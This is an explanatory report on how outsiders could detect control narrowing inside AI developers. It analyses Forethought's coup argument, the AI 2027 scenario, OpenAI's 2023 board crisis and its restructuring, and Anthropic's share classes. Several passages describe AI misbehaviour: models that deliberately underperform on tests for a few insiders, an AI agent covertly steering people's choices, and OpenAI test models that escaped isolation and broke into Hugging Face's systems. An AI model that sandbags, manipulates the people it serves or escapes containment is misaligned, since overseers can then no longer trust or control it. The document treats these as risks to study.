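# Observable signs of concentrating control inside AI developers

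## What concentrating control means and how outsiders could detect it

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many people inside each company have some control over those systems, including directors who can dismiss the chief executive, executives who approve releases, researchers who design and train the models, and engineers who keep the computers running. Internal concentration means a fall in the number of people inside a developer whose agreement is needed to direct its strongest systems and make its main decisions. In some forecasts of advanced AI, that number falls to a few, or to one, as AI systems take over work that employees do now. Most people with a stake in this are outside the company and would have to judge from public evidence such as share filings, resignations, product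 releases and safety reports.

Renta (2025), in *Who Will Control AI?*, distinguishes the monopoly power of large technology companies from the concentration of that corporate power in the hands of a few individuals. Either can exist without the other. Ten equally matched developers, each under one unchecked founder, would make a competitive market with concentrated control in every firm. A single dominant developer with a strong board and a staff willing to object would have monopoly power without concentrated internal control.

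### Counting the people whose agreement matters

*The Logic of Political Survival*, a 2003 book by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, divides a state into four groups, which *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) restates as N ≥ S ≥ W ≥ L. N is everyone who lives in the state, S (the selectorate) is everyone who might influence the choice of leader, W (the winning coalition) is the people whose support the leader needs to stay in power, and L is the leader. The leader falls if any member of the winning coalition prefers a challenger's offer, so each member has leverage and the leader has to reward them. If each member receives a private reward z, the total is W times z, which shrinks as W shrinks.

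In a company, it is easier to count the people needed for each decision separately. The minimal winning coalition is the smallest group whose agreement is enough to settle a given decision. On a board of seven, it has four members if the decision needs a simple majority and seven if it needs unanimity. When a rule requires k votes out of n, it takes k people to act and n − k + 1 to block, so one member can block a decision that needs unanimity. The count can differ between decisions. For example, replacing the chief executive may take four directors, while releasing a model may take two executives.

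A small coalition is not in itself a sign of trouble, since companies are hierarchies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety organisation Apollo Research of how far AI companies have delegated research to AI agents, places the consequential go/no-go decisions with senior people: chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees. Internal concentration means a fall in the number of people whose agreement matters, whatever that number was at the start. The count includes people whom no document mentions.

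Three kinds of control can become concentrated inside an AI developer. The first is legal authority, meaning the power to appoint directors, remove the chief executive or sell the company. The second is access to the strongest models, which depends on the terms of use as well as permission. An employee who can use a model only through a monitored tool has less access than an executive with an unmonitored copy. The third is command of the research work, meaning the ability to decide what the company builds next and to get it built, which requires computing power (compute) and people or AI agents. One kind of control can become concentrated without the others. For example, a founder may hold most of the votes while thousands of employees use the best model every day. Access to the newest model may also narrow to a team of twenty without any change to the board's powers or the company's charter.

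Formal control, the power that charters, shares and board seats give on paper, also differs from effective control, the power to get a decision carried out whatever the documents provide. Employees have almost no formal control over an AI developer. But they have considerable effective control as long as the company cannot train a model without them, because enough of them can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. A chief executive who may lawfully order a training run alone still needs the people who know how to run it, so carrying out the order takes a larger coalition than the documents require.

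People can also lose effective control while keeping their formal position. Pistillo and colleagues warn that formal human authorization may not guarantee a human decision, because people who approve options prepared by someone else tend to ratify the recommendation. They cite a trial in which participants picked, 86% of the time, the option that their AI agent had covert instructions to favour. That setting is quite different from a safety committee deciding on a release, but the result gives a reason to expect that influence over a decision could move elsewhere while the number of signatures stayed the same. Pistillo and colleagues mainly worry that it would move to AI systems with goals of their own. It could equally move to the people who instruct those systems, and the two cases would look much alike from outside the company.

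### How control could narrow

The most explicit account of how control becomes concentrated is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It is mainly about the seizure of states, and much of it concerns heads of government and automated armies. One part covers AI projects themselves and distinguishes concentration within projects from concentration between them, which happens as costs rise and fewer companies can compete.

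Forethought starts from April 2025, when many people could use the best systems. Employees had "helpful-only" models, which have few safety restrictions, and the public got a more restricted version some months later. Forethought expects this to change as follows.

1. Companies restrict access to dangerous capabilities. A model that surpasses human experts at weapons research, persuasion or hacking is one that a careful developer would keep from the public for a long time, and perhaps from many of its own employees.
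2. Executives escape the restriction. A chief executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access on the ground that it raises productivity or lowers legal liability, and employees would find this hard to prevent even if they wanted to.
3. AI systems replace researchers. Researchers have access to strong models because their work requires it. Once AI does the work that reason disappears, and senior leaders may be the only people left with access, each directing a very large AI workforce.
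4. Leaders steer compute. They already influence how the company divides it, and by moving more of it to their own projects they make the systems at their disposal stronger still.
5. Leaders can hide what they have. When Forethought published the report, companies had no duty to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally. Full automation would also remove the colleagues who might notice, and a model secretly loyal to a few people could underperform on tests at their request.

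California and New York now require safety frameworks and reports from the largest developers. But according to Pistillo and colleagues, existing and proposed rules largely do not require companies to disclose how much of their research is run by AI agents.

The argument depends most on its third step. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson explained that people who try to centralise power today must rely on many others, and so must justify their actions in ways those others can support. AI systems that simply follow instructions would remove that constraint. Davidson was speaking of heads of state, but the reasoning also applies to a company whose staff might object to an order. In another interview, reproduced in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson qualified this by saying that a "phase shift"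 comes when AI can fully replace people, because a leader still depends on them while AI only assists them.

If that is right, the share of work that AI performs is a poor measure of how concentrated control is inside a company. A company could automate 50% of its research, then 80%, then 95%, and leave its effective coalition almost unchanged, as long as it still needed the people who did the rest. The coalition would shrink late and quickly, so a forecaster who extrapolated from the early percentages would overestimate concentration at first and underestimate it at the end.

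This argument is about incentives and opportunities, and several of its steps could fail. The second step looks the most avoidable. A company can log every use of its strongest model, let several people read the logs, and apply the rule to its chief executive. Forethought recommends roughly these safeguards, including information security that can withstand senior executives. Whether a chief executive would accept and keep them depends more on the company's governance than on its technology.

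AI 2027, a fictional month-by-month forecast published in April 2025, depicts much the same process at a company called OpenBrain. In January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release its new model, Agent-2, and limits knowledge of its full capabilities to an "elite silo" of the immediate team, company leaders, security staff and a few dozen government officials. Chinese spies have also infiltrated the silo. In May a government contract introduces security clearances. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some employees, including people sympathetic to AI safety who might become whistleblowers, and losing them hurts the company only somewhat because AI does so much of the work. By June most of the remaining humans can no longer contribute usefully, although research would still slow by half without them. The scenario compares the staff in September to a company's board of directors, because they are formally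 in charge of the AI systems but can barely follow what is going on.

An Oversight Committee of executives and officials then takes charge. In the version of AI 2027 in which the company slows down, the committee makes that choice by six votes to four, so six people are enough to settle the most important decision in the story. Later, all the members, now between ten and twenty, must approve any change to the document that governs the AI's behaviour, and each can read the logs of every other member's conversations with the AI. This is a large improvement as measured by the minimal winning coalition, which grows from six people to at least ten, and each member has a veto. The group is still tiny, however, and AI 2027 lists among its takeaways that a small committee holds power over the project while the public is likely to be unaware of the best capabilities.

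The scenario shows what outsiders would have seen, but it is not evidence that any of this will happen. In July 2025 the forecasters pushed their median forecast back by a year and a half. In the scenario, outsiders would have noticed that one model never came out, that a smaller one was released in July, and perhaps that some people were dismissed. The public first hears of the most advanced internal system through a leaked memo in October, nine months after the silo formed. Employees without a vote also have influence late in the story. When the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, it backs off after intense staff protests.

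### The indicators that Davidson proposed

An indicator, which scenario planners also call a signpost, is something outsiders can observe that should be more common if internal concentration is rising. In the interview in The Cognitive Revolution, the host Gus Docker asked Davidson what to measure or track to see whether the risk of an AI-enabled coup was growing. Davidson gave a fairly long list, after saying "I don't think I have an amazing answer."

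| What Davidson would track | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| The capability gap between the top AI companies, and between them and open-source models | Markets |
| How far companies share capabilities with the public or, failing that, with several trusted institutions | One company's interior |
| The revenue and net worth of particular AI companies | Markets |
| How much of the government and the military AI has automated, and how robust the guardrails are against unlawful use | Governments |
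| How much the public, the courts and Congress can see of the way companies and the executive branch use dangerous capabilities | One company's interior, and governments |
| Whether oversight of military contracting would catch someone making AI systems loyal to themselves | Governments and their suppliers |
| Standard measures of democratic health: elections, civil society, press freedom, censorship, surveillance | Governments |

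Only the entries on sharing and transparency concern the inside of a company, and both describe what leaves it. The list has no entries for board votes, resignations, the number of employees who can use the best model, or who allocates compute. It was written to answer Docker's question about coups, so someone interested in control within a company has to adapt it. For example, the capability gap between companies has an internal counterpart, the internal–released gap. This is the difference, in time or capability, between the best model a developer uses itself and the best one it offers to the public.

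Davidson also said that much of the worry came from expecting fast AI progress, combined with the weak constraints on the companies and the US executive branch, rather than from the indicators. A forecaster may hold a fairly high prior for such reasons and find that the indicators hardly change it.

### What makes an indicator useful

Intelligence analysts have long worked on a similar problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows their method, known as indications and warning, which distinguishes indicators, the signs analysts look for based on a theory, from indications, the documented instances. Davidson's list consists of indicators. A particular resignation on a particular date is an indication, and someone still has to decide how much weight to give it.

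The measure of that worth is the likelihood ratio: how probable the observation is if concentration is rising, divided by how probable it is if concentration is not rising. It combines with what the forecaster believed beforehand through Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that control is concentrating at some company, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The forecaster then observes something that is twice as likely if control is concentrating as if it isn't. This doubles the odds to 0.5, which is a probability of 0.5/1.5, or 33%. Counting companies gives the same answer. Of 100 similar companies, control is concentrating at 20 and not at the other 80. If the observation turns up at 60% of the first group and 30% of the second, it turns up at 12 and 24 companies respectively, and 12 out of 36 is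 one third. So after an observation with a likelihood ratio of 2, the forecaster still thinks control is probably not concentrating. Raising the probability from 20% to 50% takes a ratio of 4, and raising it from 20% to 90% takes a ratio of 36.

Suppose that the company announces a model too dangerous to release and keeps it for its own staff. The announcement may be alarming for other reasons, but it is weak evidence of concentrated control, because a company with widely shared control would probably do the same. If the chance of the announcement is 95% under concentration and 90% without it, the ratio is about 1.06 and the forecaster moves from 20% to 21%. With the same numbers, a decision to release the model to everyone would have had a ratio of 0.05/0.10, or one half, and would have lowered the estimate to 11%.

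The probabilities in these examples are invented, and anyone who applies the method to a real company will have to invent some too. Nobody has a record of AI developers known to have concentrated, to set beside a record of developers known not to have. The ratio is a judgment, and an honest forecaster will often give it as a range. If the ratio could lie anywhere between 1 and 4, a 20% prior leads to something between 20% and 50%. (Several indicators together raise a further difficulty, since their ratios multiply only if the indicators are independent of one another once one knows whether concentration is rising.)

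A leading indicator appears before the change it points to, and a lagging indicator appears after it. For example, a new share class that would let one person outvote everyone else is a leading indicator of that person using the power. A whistleblower's account of past events is a lagging indicator, but often a more informative one. Forethought argues that a lag of half a year, though tolerable in slow-moving industries, would be too long in AI, because once AI accelerates its own development, a delay of months could correspond to an enormous gap in capability.

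A company whose leaders are quietly gathering control has a strong incentive to look like one whose leaders are not. If a reassuring sign is easy to produce, both kinds of company will produce it, and its likelihood ratio goes to 1. A general statement that humans remain in charge is easy to make. Giving an independent body the power to dismiss the chief executive is much harder for leaders who want control, at least if the body is really independent. Promises fall between these two, depending on their wording. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has agreed to share its models with the British government's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as external deployment only. It therefore keeps the agreement while telling the institute nothing about the systems that matter, which it uses only internally.

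Pistillo and colleagues propose a test that would be harder to fake. An assessor would plant deliberately flawed AI proposals among those that human decision-makers must authorise, and count how many the humans override. A low count would suggest that the people with formal authority were approving whatever reached them. This comes closer than any other proposal to measuring effective control directly. However, people tend to behave better when they suspect a test, and the test would not reveal who had instructed the AI.

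The test needs the company's cooperation. The last property, visibility, concerns what outsiders can see without it. They can read charters and securities filings, try the released models, and notice when a well-known researcher leaves. They usually cannot see who has permission to run an unreleased model, whose use of it goes unmonitored, or how a company divides its compute. Pistillo and colleagues found that companies' disclosures about how much research they have handed over to AI are voluntary and sporadic, that each company uses its own metrics, and that the reports accompanying new models do not describe how the company organises its research. They also concluded that no single measure can reliably capture how far the handover has gone. Of the three things that can concentrate, legal authority is therefore the easiest to observe, but Forethought's mechanism works mainly through the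 other two, access and command of the work.

### Ordinary causes and an outcome that may never appear

The main objection to looking for these signs is that nearly all of them have ordinary business causes. Researchers leave for better offers, founders in other industries have also kept voting control, and companies automate work to save money. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) gives reasons for keeping the best model internal that apply to any competitive firm: an internal system can work with sensitive user data and confidential strategy, it can automate scarce expertise, and some of its uses are too valuable or too risky to offer to customers. Even a company with an exemplary board would have these incentives.

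The objection is right that a common innocent cause makes an observation likely even without concentration, which moves the ratio towards 1. But such a cause does not show that concentration is absent, because business motives alone can drive the process that Forethought describes. In one of its illustrations, a company builds an AI system to replace senior engineers. Some engineers want the system to observe ethical constraints beyond the law, but management argues successfully that this would hurt productivity. The company ends up with a workforce that will carry out any legal instruction, even though nobody was planning to seize control.

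It also helps to separate events that concentrate control from events that merely suggest it. If a new class of shares gives one person most of the votes, legal authority has concentrated, whatever the motive. An outsider needs a likelihood ratio only when using the filing to infer something hidden, such as whether that person also has private use of the strongest model. Much of the disagreement over particular companies comes from confusing the change itself with what it might suggest. One side points to a change that plainly happened, and the other replies that it proves nothing about what is going on inside.

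The other half of the objection is harder to answer. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but someone forecasting concentration of control may never learn whether it happened. Qureshi reports Hadshar's view that AI could concentrate power to an extreme degree without a coup or any dramatic moment. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* summarises a primer on internal deployment, meaning a company's use of a model by its own staff and systems, whether or not the public can use it. According to that summary, companies could amass great power undetected and, where they lack internal checks, a small group or one individual could use it. If so, a long quiet period is weak evidence of safety, since outsiders would observe quiet either way. Nor can anyone score a forecast that control has concentrated at a given company. Forecasters can score narrower questions with public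 answers, such as whether a board will still have an independent majority on a given date, but the link from those answers to effective control remains a matter of argument.

The remaining questions about each case are what outsiders saw, what else would explain it, and what it implies about who controls the company.

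## OpenAI's board crisis of 2023 and its new legal structure

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had the job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. No other AI developer has had such a public test of whether the people with formal control can enforce a decision. OpenAI has since changed its legal structure under competing pressure from investors and two state attorneys general, but it is not clear that a dismissal would be any more likely to last today.

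### The structure before the crisis

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its charity papers (OpenAI, 2017) include a certificate of incorporation as a non-stock corporation, which has no shareholders who could vote the directors out. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, with a cap on what investors could earn. Employees and investors owned most of the operating business through a holding company, and Microsoft had a minority stake. The nonprofit reportedly held about 2% of the equity, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a group of lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who opposed the later changes.

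With that 2%, the nonprofit's board ran the whole enterprise. Its directors had no duty to protect the investors' money, and they had to put profit second to OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general acts for a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

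The bylaws let a majority of the board remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The investors Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left the board during 2023, which cut it from nine members to six and the majority from five to four. Three of the remaining six worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president and chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Altman and Brockman needed one more vote to block a dismissal but did not have Sutskever's support.

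### Five days in November

At about noon San Francisco time on Friday the 17th, the four other directors removed Altman. He had learned of it on a video call five to ten minutes beforehand. The board's public explanation was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft had little notice. Within hours Brockman resigned, along with the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, and two researchers, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor.

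By Saturday the directors were discussing Altman's return. The Verge reported that they agreed in principle to resign but then missed a deadline. Several investors, including Microsoft and Thrive Capital, wanted Altman back. Thrive, a venture firm, was about to lead a purchase of OpenAI shares that valued the company at $86 billion.

Altman and Brockman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati, whom the board had put in charge two days earlier, was now pushing for a new board along with two other senior executives. The directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, after at least two other candidates reportedly turned them down. Dozens of employees announced they were resigning.

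On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman would lead a new AI research team there, and that Brockman, Pachocki, Mądry and Sidor would join it. The same day 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board did. Sutskever signed it too, and apologised publicly for taking part in Altman's dismissal.

The settlement came on the night of the 21st. Altman returned as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman got a board seat back, and he agreed to an investigation of his conduct. D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined as a member. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when the investigation ended.

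### Why the dismissal did not hold

No court or shareholder overturned the board's vote to remove Altman, and he was out of office by Friday afternoon. The directors could appoint a new chief executive, but they depended on employees to train models and keep ChatGPT online, and nearly everyone who could do that work was prepared to leave.

Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. They owned part of the business, and the share purchase would let them sell some of their stake for cash, but The Information reported that his removal put the deal at risk. In the terms of *The Logic of Political Survival*, Altman's return carried a private reward for each supporter, and the directors had no comparable reward to offer.

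Leaving would also have been unusually easy for employees. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, also supplied it with compute, because its investment consisted partly of computing credits. Once Microsoft had hired Altman, anyone who resigned could work there under the same leader and with plenty of compute. This made the threat in the letter credible, and the directors could do nothing to change that.

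Four board members were enough to dismiss Altman, but to make the dismissal last they would also have needed Microsoft to accept it and enough of the staff to support it for the company to keep running. It is hard to say how many employees that would have taken. The 745 who threatened to leave are probably an overestimate, because losing a few dozen senior researchers and executives might have been enough to stop the company functioning. Even so, keeping Altman out would have required the cooperation of several times as many people as dismissing him did.

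The three outside directors had no jobs at OpenAI to lose, which probably made them more willing to act, but it did not give them allies among the staff. The share of independent directors on a board, a common measure of good governance, is at best evidence that the board would be willing to confront a chief executive, and is little help in predicting whether it would win.

The crisis can also be read as reassuring evidence that control of the company was not concentrated at all, because 700 employees could reverse a decision by four directors in under a week. Davidson's argument that leaders who depend on many people must act in ways those people can support applies to boards as much as to presidents. On this view, the staff checked a small group, the board, that was exercising power without explaining itself.

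The 2023 crisis can reasonably be read as showing that many people mattered at OpenAI. But the staff used their power to restore Altman as chief executive against the board, the only body that could dismiss him, and nothing in those five days indicates whether they would have used it against him. The letter was also not a secret ballot. Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman, and most of them also had shares to sell. Employees can act as a check only while the company needs them, and those who disliked the outcome could do little except leave, as some safety staff did over the following months.

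### What outsiders could see, and when

Several of the relevant facts were public before the crisis. The board's removal rules and vacancies showed that four votes were now enough to remove a member, which suggested that the chief executive was becoming easier to dismiss rather than gaining control. There were also visible conflicts of interest, since half of the directors were executives of the company they supervised, and Sutskever reported to Altman as an employee while overseeing him as a director. The share sale was probably the most useful sign, because it gave staff and investors a large financial reason to resist any upheaval. An observer who considered the sale might have doubted that a dismissal would last, even though the board's structure alone suggested it would.

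The reasons for the dismissal came out much more slowly. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale finished its investigation and concluded that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal". That is a narrow finding, since conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one. According to The New Yorker, many employees and executives had expected a written report, but none was released.

Toner gave the former directors' side in May 2024. She said Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that two executives had reported "psychological abuse" and supplied screenshots. In April 2026 The New Yorker described a dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever and others had compiled for the board, which accused Altman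 of a consistent pattern of lying. Toner and Sutskever had both voted for the dismissal and had reason to defend it, though the dossier consisted partly of internal messages written beforehand. The dossier reached the public 29 months after the dismissal, and Forethought considers even a six-month lag too long in this industry.

Elon Musk, a co-founder who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. Ruwitch (2026) reported that Musk wanted the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims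 (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) adds that the judge thought an appeal would be difficult, because whether Musk had sued in time was a question of fact rather than law.

The evidence about who controls OpenAI comes from what directors said under oath and what the trial made public, which included Brockman's personal work journals, according to SFist's *Federal jury and judge side with OpenAI* (2026). The verdict is not evidence on that question because the case ended before jurors could weigh its merits, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* notes.

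A September 2026 review by Not For Private Gain (2026) of whether OpenAI was keeping its promises includes two pieces of testimony relevant to present-day control. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information. Kolter reported no pushback. Taylor, asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, replied that the for-profit company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not think of the nonprofit as an overseer. That may be right, but Taylor was asked about research staff, and the answer need not imply anything about oversight.

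Kolter's testimony deserves more weight, because a purely ornamental committee would be less likely to delay anything. But managers who wanted the committee to look effective could easily accept a short delay, and the public does not know which models were delayed or for how long. A likelihood ratio between 0.5 and 1 seems fair, which would lower the earlier 20% prior to between 11% and 20%.

### The recapitalisation of October 2025

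Investors had no votes on the nonprofit's board, but they had leverage through the $6.6 billion they invested in late 2024. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, that money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company without profit caps. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a for-profit company that would run the business by itself, with a separate nonprofit for charitable work. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. It completed the restructuring, known as a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025.

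The business is now OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose charter also names a public benefit, which its directors must balance against the stockholders' financial interests. The form on its own is a weak constraint. Not For Private Gain points out that only stockholders can sue if directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation neglect the benefit, and that the law requires neither a majority of independent directors nor reports to the public. Nearly all the limits on OpenAI's management come from the extra terms that the two states negotiated.

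The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists Microsoft's stake as roughly 27% and the combined stake of investors and current and former employees as 47%. The foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that this gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed when it should be judging safety. New investment has since diluted the foundation's stake to about 22.5% and Microsoft's to about 23.3%.

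The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, regardless of these percentages. The shares give the foundation's board the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the right to remove them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the foundation's written approval before the company can change its mission, sell itself or create new shares that vote on directors. Class N belongs to a board, unlike the special shares that individual founders hold at some other AI companies. The board may give the shares up. It must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to any amendment that would weaken them, which gives the attorney general enough time to object but no power to veto the change.

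The two states obtained stronger terms on safety. The company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the foundation and can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but may attend board meetings and see board papers. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 document that sets out the committee's full authority.

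Critics doubted from the start that any of this amounted to control. Those interviewed for CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) saw many ways the company could end up making the decisions. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That goes too far, since the board tried to do so in November 2023 and, by Kolter's account, its committee has since delayed models. It would be easier to defend the claim that the nonprofit has never prevailed against the chief executive on something he cared about.

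The more serious weakness is that the two boards have almost the same members. When the recapitalisation closed, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said this was to avoid "fragmented governance". The foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but its own directors would mostly be dismissing themselves. Not For Private Gain adds that, if most of the directors are loyal to the company first, the Class N shares mainly protect them from large stockholders such as Microsoft.

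Both states required a second foundation-only director within a year. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had not named one. It also objected that the two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sat on both boards and ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit. Christiano sits on the safety committee and is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment is stronger evidence of intent than a statement would be, because he has a reputation for independence to protect and has spent his career working on the risks that the committee is supposed to judge.

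### Removing the chief executive and stopping a release

Both of these decisions are checks on management. A small minimal winning coalition is therefore reassuring here, because few people have to agree to use the check. The table shows the effect of each change, assuming that boards and committees decide by simple majority.

| Change | Coalition for removing the chief executive | Coalition for stopping a release |
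|---|---|---|
| Three directors leave in 2023 | Shrank from five of nine to four of six | Shrank in the same way, as the board managed the business |
| New directors join, 2024 to 2026 | Grew to five of nine on the company's board | Grew for the full board |
| Safety committee gains power to halt releases | No change | Shrank to a majority of the committee |
| Stockholders gain a vote on removing directors, 2025 | No change to the smallest group; adds a slow second route | No change |
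| Christiano joins the foundation's board | No change: still six on the foundation's board and five on the company's | Changes who decides more than how many |
| More large investors and cloud suppliers | Probably grew in practice | Little change |

The figure of nine is the seven company directors OpenAI lists plus the two who joined in July. Counted the same way, the foundation's board has eleven members, so a majority of six could replace the company's directors and get a new chief executive that way. All six could be people who sit on both boards.

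Altman's formal position is weaker than it was in November 2023. He then needed three of six votes to survive, including his own and Brockman's. He now needs five of nine, and he is the only executive on the board. But there is little reason to think a dismissal would be more likely to last. The directors still depend on staff who own shares, and those shares are worth far more than they were. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. According to Tom's Hardware, $50 billion of this came from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. These companies have even more to lose from an upheaval than Thrive did.

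Microsoft's hold over OpenAI has loosened somewhat. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, although OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's services. If the board dismissed Altman today and Microsoft took his side, the board could turn to other suppliers, but it would also have more companies to reassure.

The stockholders' power to remove directors is more limited than it seems. According to Not For Private Gain, they can remove a director with two-thirds of the votes, but can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow shareholdings and the foundation is opposed, the other stockholders have 77.5% of the votes, but only 54.2% without Microsoft, which is short of two-thirds. Microsoft could therefore block any such attempt, and even if one succeeded, the foundation would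 choose the replacements.

The new structure has made the most difference to how a release can be stopped. In 2023, stopping one would have required four directors who knew it was coming, and by Toner's account the board was not told about ChatGPT in advance. Now a majority of the committee can stop a release, which would be three people if the committee has five members, and its chair is entitled to the information that the company's directors receive. A majority of the full foundation board could presumably take this power away, but it would have to notify the attorneys general first.

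It is less certain how much the committee learns in time to act. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, and its members are part-time. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had taken a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes. The power to halt releases also does little to prevent harm from unreleased models. The committee's remit covers "model development" as well as deployment, but OpenAI has not explained what that lets the committee stop.

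A stock market listing could change several of these answers. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported in June that the company had submitted preliminary documents to the US securities regulator. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported that in September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, telling Fortune there was too much to do on safety and alignment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that the listing was expected in the first half of 2027. It also reported that OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having lowered both targets because investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

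Raising $20 billion at that valuation would dilute existing holders by less than 2%, so it would hardly affect the calculation about Microsoft's veto. The terms of the Class N shares matter much more. OpenAI's filing is still confidential, but a company has to publish a prospectus before it lists, and that should show whether the foundation keeps its sole right to appoint directors and whether the safety committee keeps its contractual power to approve releases after the listing. The loss of either power would be direct evidence that legal authority over OpenAI had moved, so outsiders would not need a likelihood ratio to infer it.

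## Anthropic's share classes and one-person control at xAI and Meta

Anthropic published its prospectus for an initial public offering (IPO), the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, while OpenAI's is still confidential. Under the structure Anthropic describes, people who buy the shares would have almost no say in the company, because a majority of seven founders would decide most stockholder votes and a five-seat trust would choose most of the directors.

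### The five classes of stock

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, like OpenAI, so the details that matter are in its five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the total | Full |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
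| F | Founder LLC, a company the seven founders own | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors the trust does not choose | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors; no general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Classes F and T consist of one share each. Anthropic plans to issue the Class F share immediately before the offering closes. The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. The LLC votes the Class F share as a majority of its seven members choose, so any four of them control it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). A September draft of the filing had the same rule, according to a Reuters report reproduced in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic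 leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not a member. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company said it was still fair to call him a co-founder. Leaving him out lowered the number of votes needed for a majority from five to four. With eight members, the vote could also have split four to four.

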